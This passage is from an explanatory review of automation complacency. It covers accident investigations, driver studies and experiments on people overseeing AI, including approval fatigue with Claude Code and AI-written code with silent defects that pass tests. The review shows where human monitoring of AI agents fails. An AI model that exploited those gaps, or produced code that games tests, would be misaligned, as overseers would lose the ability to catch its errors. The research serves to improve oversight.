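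A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues had more hopeful results. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. The researchers were more careful in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), where they wrote that doctors had worked both with and without AI throughout, so any skill gained from AI was hard to isolate, and that the studies of deskilling differed too much for a definite conclusion. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, also calls the evidence inconsistent.

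Deskilling might matter little to patients if the AI is always available and the doctor and machine together do better than the doctor once did alone. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals that compared 42 facilities using AI with 97 that did not. Doctors at every skill level detected more adenomas with AI. A comparison with so many control facilities could also reveal deskilling if researchers measured how doctors in both groups performed without AI.

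### Skills that nobody acquired

All the pilots in Casner's simulator had learned to fly by hand before automation took over much of the work. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about manual skill may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators.

Such a loss can take decades to appear. If careers last 30 years and people join and retire at a steady rate, ten years after a company automates a task, a third of its staff will never have done the task by hand. The other two-thirds may perform as well as ever, and newcomers ask them for help. A study that tracks experienced workers for a few months would find no decline.

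Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment on people learning something new. The participants were 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

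The programmers with AI did significantly worse on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

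Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
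| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as those without it, or better. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups were tiny. The two people who scored 86 per cent may have been unusually curious and would perhaps have learned a lot under any conditions. The randomised comparison shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that telling people to ask for explanations would restore it.

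The experiment measured what people knew minutes after a single short session, so we can't tell from it whether the AI group would catch up or fall further behind after a month of using Trio at work. The participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do the coding themselves, because composing a question makes people think about the task. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

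Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret because people who have learned from AI can produce the same work as people who have merely relied on it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that enforces no limit on AI use, and linked them to two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding people who used it instead of practice. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work would have trouble telling the two groups apart. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about society as a whole. Records of AI use show which tasks people complete, but not whether they are becoming more able to do them alone, so existing data cannot settle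 whether AI is eroding skill formation.

### Doing a task and judging it

People can lose the ability to do a task and still be able to judge whether someone else has done it well. A programmer may forget the exact form of a command but still recognise that a program will fail when two users save a file at once. Partly for this reason, Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they thought mattered more for supervising AI. The gap between people who had used AI and those who hadn't was largest on debugging, perhaps because people without AI had met more errors and had to resolve them. However, the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and each type contributed only a few points.

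People can also keep their manual skills and still judge badly. When the altimeter lagged in Casner's simulator, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude and disregarded the flight director. Better hand-flying would not have prevented this error, because they were following a wrong reading. A pilot overseeing automation first needs to cross-check and diagnose, and needs manual skill after deciding to take over. An overseer who only approves or rejects a machine's work may never need the manual skill, except to learn what good work looks like.

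A doctor overseeing an AI detection system during a colonoscopy has to spot growths that the system misses and reject its false alarms. Spotting missed growths is much like searching without AI, so the detection rate without AI, which the colonoscopy studies measured, is some evidence of how well doctors can do it. That rate is very little evidence of how well they can reject false alarms.

The difference between losing a skill and never having learned it is becoming more important as people use AI for work they could not do themselves. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9 per cent said they used AI to take on work that had been beyond their abilities. These developers have to judge work in areas where they may never have learned what mistakes look like. The survey relied on self-reports, so it cannot show how well they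 judge it.

An experiment could measure the two abilities separately. Researchers would randomly assign people to do a task themselves or delegate it to AI for several months. Everyone would then do the task unaided and review finished work containing planted errors. Researchers would use the errors caught and the false alarms to calculate a d′ for judgement. If the people who delegated were slower and clumsier at the task than the others but had the same d′, they would have lost a skill without becoming worse at recognising errors.

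## What do accidents and field studies show?

Accident investigations show that experienced crews can overlook a failed machine for more than a day, or take over from one and lose control within a minute. These investigations can't show how often this happens, because investigators rarely study the failures that operators catch. Studies of ordinary drivers provide some of the missing evidence, and they find that people look away from the road more when the car steers itself. However, flying has become far safer during the decades in which airlines automated it.

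### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates without correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west of its route. At 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

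According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. All three watch officers knew what the letters meant. They testified that they had not seen them, although they read coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position. The error in that position grew by only about half a mile an hour, so it never looked suddenly wrong.

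The officers relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. It had worked for the failures they knew, in which the signal broke up and the map jumped on the radar screen. But now both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they always agreed. The hourly plots couldn't reveal the error either, because they also came from the GPS. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the difference would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two.

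That evening the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the right buoy. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The captain asked about the buoys five times that afternoon and evening, but he checked the ship's progress on the same map and plots as his officers.

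The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have believed they no longer needed two independent sources of position. Moray's objection that even an ideal observer misses some failures is weak here, because a fault in the gauge experiments vanished after ten seconds, while this one lasted more than 33 hours and kept growing. One proper comparison with Loran-C on the last afternoon would have revealed it and taken perhaps a minute.

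The manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

### Air France 447

Nobody noticed the failure on the *Royal Majesty*, whereas the pilots of Air France Flight 447 noticed theirs within seconds but didn't understand what was happening to the aircraft. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence from the flight recorders.

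| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes control and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
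| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In this accident, which killed everyone aboard, the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers are programmed to ignore readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot at the controls later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. To someone who didn't know why it had stopped, lowering the nose could have seemed to cause the alarm, even though it was the correct action.

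The BEA attributed the accident to a chain of events that began with inconsistent airspeed readings and the pilots' inappropriate control inputs. The pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, and then did not recognise the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The investigators also cited the shock of the autopilot's sudden disconnection and the lack of a clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

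Closer monitoring would probably not have helped much, since the aircraft had been flying normally until the autopilot disconnected. The pilots faced the difficulty Bainbridge described, of taking over from an automatic system with no time to build up a picture of the situation. It is not clear that they had lost a skill, because their training had never included flying by hand at that altitude and they may never have learned to do it.

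The BEA also criticised the assumption behind the safety procedures that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then quickly work out which procedure to use. In this case, the pilots couldn't control the aircraft, which made it harder to diagnose the fault. Diagnosis alone might not have been enough, since nearly all the pilots in Casner's simulator diagnosed a similar fault and still set off the stall warning.

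### Asiana 214

The automation on Asiana Flight 214 had not broken down. The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013, with an experienced captain who was learning to fly the type and an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He then switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally keeps the aircraft at a chosen speed, but this combination of actions made it stop doing so, and nobody in the cockpit noticed.

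AIN's *Asiana 214* describes what followed. As the aircraft sank at 1,500 feet a minute, the instructor said only "sink rate". About a mile and a half from the runway, the aircraft dropped below the correct approach path and its target speed. The captain raised the nose to stop it sinking, but with the engines at idle this slowed it further. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. Four seconds later, the instructor pushed the throttles forward, just as the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. He called for the landing to be abandoned only after that, and the Flight Safety Foundation explains that by then the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

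The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the captain unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. It also faulted Boeing's documentation for inadequately describing the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014).

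The captain could have seen that the aircraft was slowing down without understanding the autothrottle. Investigators thought more practice at flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped him recognise the falling speed and add power, and they recommended that Asiana allow more manual flying. But he was new to the aircraft, so the accident is poor evidence that automation had eroded a skill he once had. It better supports the idea that pilots may stop checking whether a machine is doing the job they expect it to do.

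### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

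The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it detected that a collision was imminent. But Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. They left it to the operator to intervene during the delay, while the operator was relying on the car.

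The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of its operators. The investigators listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

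Investigators usually have to infer complacency from a missed warning, but here a camera had recorded where the operator was looking. The case also qualifies the laboratory finding that complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only job, because the operator in Tempe had no other job and still did something else.

### What accident reports leave out

These four accidents illustrate different problems but cannot show how common each one is. In 2019 Valerie Gawron compiled a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. A later reviewer classed 58 per cent of them as involving out-of-the-loop or situation-awareness problems. In 27 per cent the crew was confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36 per cent they struggled to make it do what they wanted. Some cases involved more than one problem. The reviewer was defending the lumberjack effect against its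 critics, so a more sceptical reader might have sorted the cases differently.

The figure of 58 per cent describes only accidents and incidents that somebody had already linked to automation. To learn how dangerous it is to be out of the loop, we would also need to know how often crews are out of the loop on flights that end normally. If p is that share of flights, and the list is representative, being out of the loop multiplies the risk of one of these events by

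(0.58 / p) / (0.42 / (1 − p))

An accident list cannot show how much riskier flights are when the crew is out of the loop, because that depends on how often crews are out of the loop on all flights. If it happens on 10 per cent of flights, the risk is about 12 times as high, but if it happens on 58 per cent, the risk is no higher.

Accident reports also omit the failures that operators caught. Suppose ten accident reports each describe a failure that the crew missed. If crews caught another ten, the catch rate is 50 per cent, but if they caught 10,000, it is 99.9 per cent. The reports would look the same in both cases. They leave out lapses that had no serious consequences, too. The BEA found that before Air France 447, crews on other flights had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed without crashing, and that the aviation industry had not noticed the pattern.

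Hindsight makes it harder to judge what operators should have noticed. Anyone who knows where the *Royal Majesty* was can see that the red lights were a warning. But when the second officer saw them, a detailed map showed the ship in the shipping lane, and he had to decide whether to doubt the map or the significance of the lights. An investigator who knows the ship's true position can easily mistake his decision for complacency. This doesn't excuse the officer's false report about the buoy, but the number of missed clues in an accident report makes the danger seem more obvious than it was.

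### Drivers with partial automation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying drivers, whom they can observe whether or not anything goes wrong. A partially automated car controls steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared this kind of driving with manual driving. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more of the behaviour or workload when the automation was on. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

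| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Doing other things, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing other things, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The finding that drivers look away from the road more is the most convincing. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, and it did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which a driver may need to check to supervise the car. But glances elsewhere off the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations. Individual studies disagreed, and some found no change in where drivers looked.

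The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as texting, is weaker. The overall effect depends heavily on three simulator samples, and there are signs that studies with null results went unpublished. Drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt, so they may be more willing to pick up a phone.

On average, supervising an automated car was no less work than driving. Some studies found that automation reduced workload and others found that it increased it, partly because they measured workload differently. So spare capacity during supervision may not be why drivers look away. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for stimulation, but that explanation fits awkwardly with their own finding on workload.

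Most of these experiments lasted less than three hours, which is too short for a driver to develop the trust that comes from months without trouble. In one of the longer studies in the review, Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, drivers spent more total time looking away from the road, and their longest glance away was longer, though their average glance was not. They were no more likely overall to do visual tasks unrelated to driving, but they were more likely to browse on their phones.

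Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks. They handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the driving. This is consistent with drivers learning from uneventful journeys that they can pay less attention, but ten drivers is a very small sample. In a larger study by Dunn and colleagues (2021), one group of 30 drivers looked away more with the automation on, but another group of 120 did not.

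Drivers on ordinary journeys also choose when to switch the automation on. If they use it mostly on quiet motorways, they may look away more because the road is easy rather than because the car is steering. Looking away for longer does not necessarily lead to more crashes, since drivers may do it mainly when little can go wrong. These studies measured attention, so they don't show how many hazards the drivers missed.

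### Safer flying

Airlines have the longest record of large-scale automation. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
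| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 over this period. Airliners with computerised flight management and electronic displays entered service in the early 1980s and gradually replaced older types, so any harm from this automation did not outweigh the other improvements.

The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from automation. The risk had already halved between the first two periods, before most airlines had the new aircraft. Engines, weather forecasting, collision warnings, air traffic control and crew training improved as well. Comparing newer aircraft with older ones doesn't isolate the effect of automation either, because the newer ones are usually better in other ways too, and the airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better.

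Accidents can become rarer even while pilots catch a smaller share of failures, as long as the failures themselves become rare enough. So the figures also don't show that pilots are as good as ever at catching failures.

Better machines can also make human error look like a growing problem when it is shrinking. An airline industry might once have had 100 accidents a year, ten of them involving trouble with automation, and now have only ten a year, five of them involving such trouble. The share of accidents involving automation trouble would have risen from 10 to 50 per cent, even though the number of those accidents had halved.

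## Do people overseeing AI show the same pattern?

People overseeing AI miss many of its errors, and in one experiment they spent less time on each decision when the AI was more accurate. Other experiments tested people with a single AI system, so they can show that oversight is poor but not that it worsens as AI improves. Workplace records show some signs that people check AI's work less than a colleague's and some that they check it more.

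### Recruiters with better and worse advice

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. One group worked alone. The others had an AI that recommended whether to interview, and it was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or practically all of the time, depending on the group. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for correct decisions. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

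| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

The recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75 per cent AI than with the 85 per cent AI, a highly significant difference that the complacency account predicts. But recruiters with the 85 per cent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference arose because the worse AI made people work more, not because the better AI made them work less. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI didn't click on significantly more sections of the applications, so they probably spent the extra time reading or thinking.

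The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the worse AI made better judgements, but the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5. When he scored each decision on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiter's confidence, recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

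Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had always followed it. They overruled it often enough to lower that to 74 per cent. An employer who wanted the most correct decisions would have wanted these recruiters to intervene less. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some", so we can't tell whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or the wording. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time.

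The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters caught the AI's mistakes. Each time a recruiter overrules the AI, the decision changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The number of overruled decisions and the difference between the AI's accuracy and the recruiter's are therefore enough to calculate how many changes of each kind there were.

| Per 100 applications | 85% AI | 75% AI |
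|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 15 | 25 |
| Times the recruiter overruled the AI | 26 | 47 |
| Mistakes corrected | 8 | 24 |
| Right answers spoiled | 18 | 23 |

Recruiters would have caught about half of the better AI's mistakes and nearly all of the worse AI's. The direction of this difference is more credible than its size, because the figure for the worse AI is hard to believe. Recruiters working alone got 28 per cent of applications wrong, so they should not have been able to correct almost every mistake the AI made. If they had ignored the AI and made their errors independently of it, they would still have agreed with it about 61 per cent of the time, but they agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Perhaps the AI's mistakes happened to fall on applications that people found easy, or perhaps its accuracy on these 32 applications differed from the advertised 75 per cent.

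Dell'Acqua also offers a model in which a better AI leads to worse decisions. Careful checking always reveals the truth, but it takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter therefore checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. In a simplified version, suppose C is 0.2 and every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong. If the AI is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the recruiter checks every application and gets them all right. If it is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the recruiter checks none and gets 85 per cent right.

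The recruiter in this example is better off with the better AI, since 0.85 for no effort is more than the 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from trying hard. Only the employer loses, so the model describes a conflict of interest rather than carelessness. The model also assumes that people who try hard are always right. The real recruiters were less accurate than either AI when they worked alone, and for such people more effort may improve decisions only slightly.

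### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent takes actions itself, such as editing files or running commands. A common safeguard is to require a person's approval before each action. Most requests are harmless, so people may get into the habit of approving them without examining them, which is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a workspace set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 16 per cent).

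Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although Mackworth's observers had a much higher detection rate at the start and it fell by a much smaller proportion. It also resembles complacency, because each harmless request is further evidence that the agent can be trusted. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to insert the command. If testers who clicked through quickly also received more requests, those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

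Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17 per cent of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have missed more than 870. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving everything from earlier work with agents, and others may not have understood the command. They also had little reason to care, since the workspace contained none of their own files. A programmer whose own company's database was at risk might look more closely.

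The catch rate alone also doesn't show whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands early on and 0.5 per cent later, their sensitivity, d′, would have been about 0.9 at both times, and they would only have become more reluctant to refuse anything. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands throughout, d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so both are possible. Even a d′ of 0.9 is very low for commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, which suggests that many testers did not read them.

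Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default, so it had a commercial interest in the finding that people approve dangerous commands. An outside research firm recruited the testers and recorded their choices, which offers some protection against bias, but the announcement gives few details of the method. More importantly, the experiment could not show whether people catch a smaller share of dangerous requests when an agent is reliable, because every tester's agent made just one. The experimenters would have had to give some testers an agent that often made dangerous requests and compare the results.

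Records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of individual requests, which is not necessarily careless, because a perfectly attentive person would approve the same share if 97 per cent of requests were harmless and useful. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently do not approve everything they see. A plan may get more attention because it is rarer and easier to understand than a command, but it also gives people more to disagree with, so the gap between the 3 and 39 per cent rejection rates overstates the difference in attention.

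Better evidence of weariness comes from people who turn off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure excludes the requests these people no longer see. But people who switch off the requests have decided how to supervise the agent, while those who approve them unread may still believe they are supervising it.

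### Letting the agent run

People who stop approving an agent's actions may still oversee it in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

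The rise in automatic approval is what we would expect if months of good work by the agent made people complacent. Anthropic instead sees a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Software suits this approach because people can run and test a program before releasing it. The August experiment gives some further support to the change, because if people catch only about one dangerous command in seven when they approve each action, they lose little protection by stopping. But that doesn't show that watching the work as a whole protects them better.

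Experienced users' extra interruptions are weaker evidence of active monitoring than they look, partly because new users can also intervene by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. If a new user refused 3 per cent of requests and the agent made three requests per turn, the user would refuse at least one request in about 9 per cent of turns, in addition to interrupting 5 per cent of them. On these assumptions, new users would intervene more often than experienced users, even though they interrupt less.

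Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. When the company used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the mix is similar for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

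Anthropic acknowledges other explanations too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the default settings, which required manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the agent a few times and leave. Someone who liked handing work over from the beginning would be more likely to stay, so the averages could rise even if nobody's behavior changed.

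Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, or about 39 per cent. Anthropic counted the interventions but not the mistakes that people overlooked, so the drop does not show whether staff caught a larger or smaller share of mistakes. The share rose if the mistakes that needed correcting fell by more than 39 per cent, and it shrank if they fell by less.

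Supervising an agent by interrupting it also creates an out-of-the-loop problem that approving each action partly avoids. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A person who returns after 45 minutes has to work out what the agent has done before they can tell whether it has gone wrong, much like Bainbridge's operator who arrives in the control room after an alarm.

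Counts of approvals and interruptions cannot confirm either reading, because a user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong produces the same record as one who is not watching. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by planting harmless errors in automatically approved sessions and recording whether experienced users catch more of them than new users.

### Errors that pass the tests

An experiment with planted errors suggests that people can check an AI agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code had a silent defect: it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers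 had warned all participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an employer couldn't use their ratings to decide which work to check again.

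Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got.

| What the participant did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly. The largest drop-off was between running any check and running a relevant one. In one task, the agent had to calculate what a customer owed, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show a balance that wasn't zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of this kind but did not realise what it meant, much like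 the students in the life-support experiment who opened the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

This looks more like Bainbridge's point that a monitor must know what correct behaviour looks like than like complacency. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection varied more with the type of defect than with skill, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

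People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. But the finding also fits the idea that people stop looking too soon, as they do in visual searches for rare targets. Some participants treated passing tests as a reason to stop, and one said later that the tasks felt unimportant.

The experiment also gives tentative evidence about how long a failure keeps people alert. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50 per cent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 per cent). If the pattern is real, people become complacent again after a single success, and an occasional failure may not keep overseers watchful.

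However, the 11 results come from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the figure from 9 to 27 per cent. A temporary boost in alertness doesn't explain the pattern well either. If the visible failure made people more alert and the effect then wore off, their catch rate should have returned to that of people who had not just seen a failure, which was about 39 per cent. A fall to 9 per cent would mean that failure followed by success left people much less alert than before. Chance or the particular mix of people seems at least as likely an explanation. Across all the tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found almost no difference between silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and those that came after it.

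Participants did improve between the two rounds of three tasks, from 28 to 51 per cent. They had seen the results of their first three solutions before the second round, and one said that learning of a failure had made them check more thoroughly. Participants were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Practice with the tasks could explain the improvement as well as wariness could.

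The agent in this study was extremely unreliable, producing faulty code in four of six tasks. If people miss most silent defects from an agent like that, high reliability cannot be the main reason. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same code believing a person had written it. Programmers miss defects in each other's work too, so some of the 43 misses may have occurred because reviewing any code is difficult.

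### Reviewing AI's code at work

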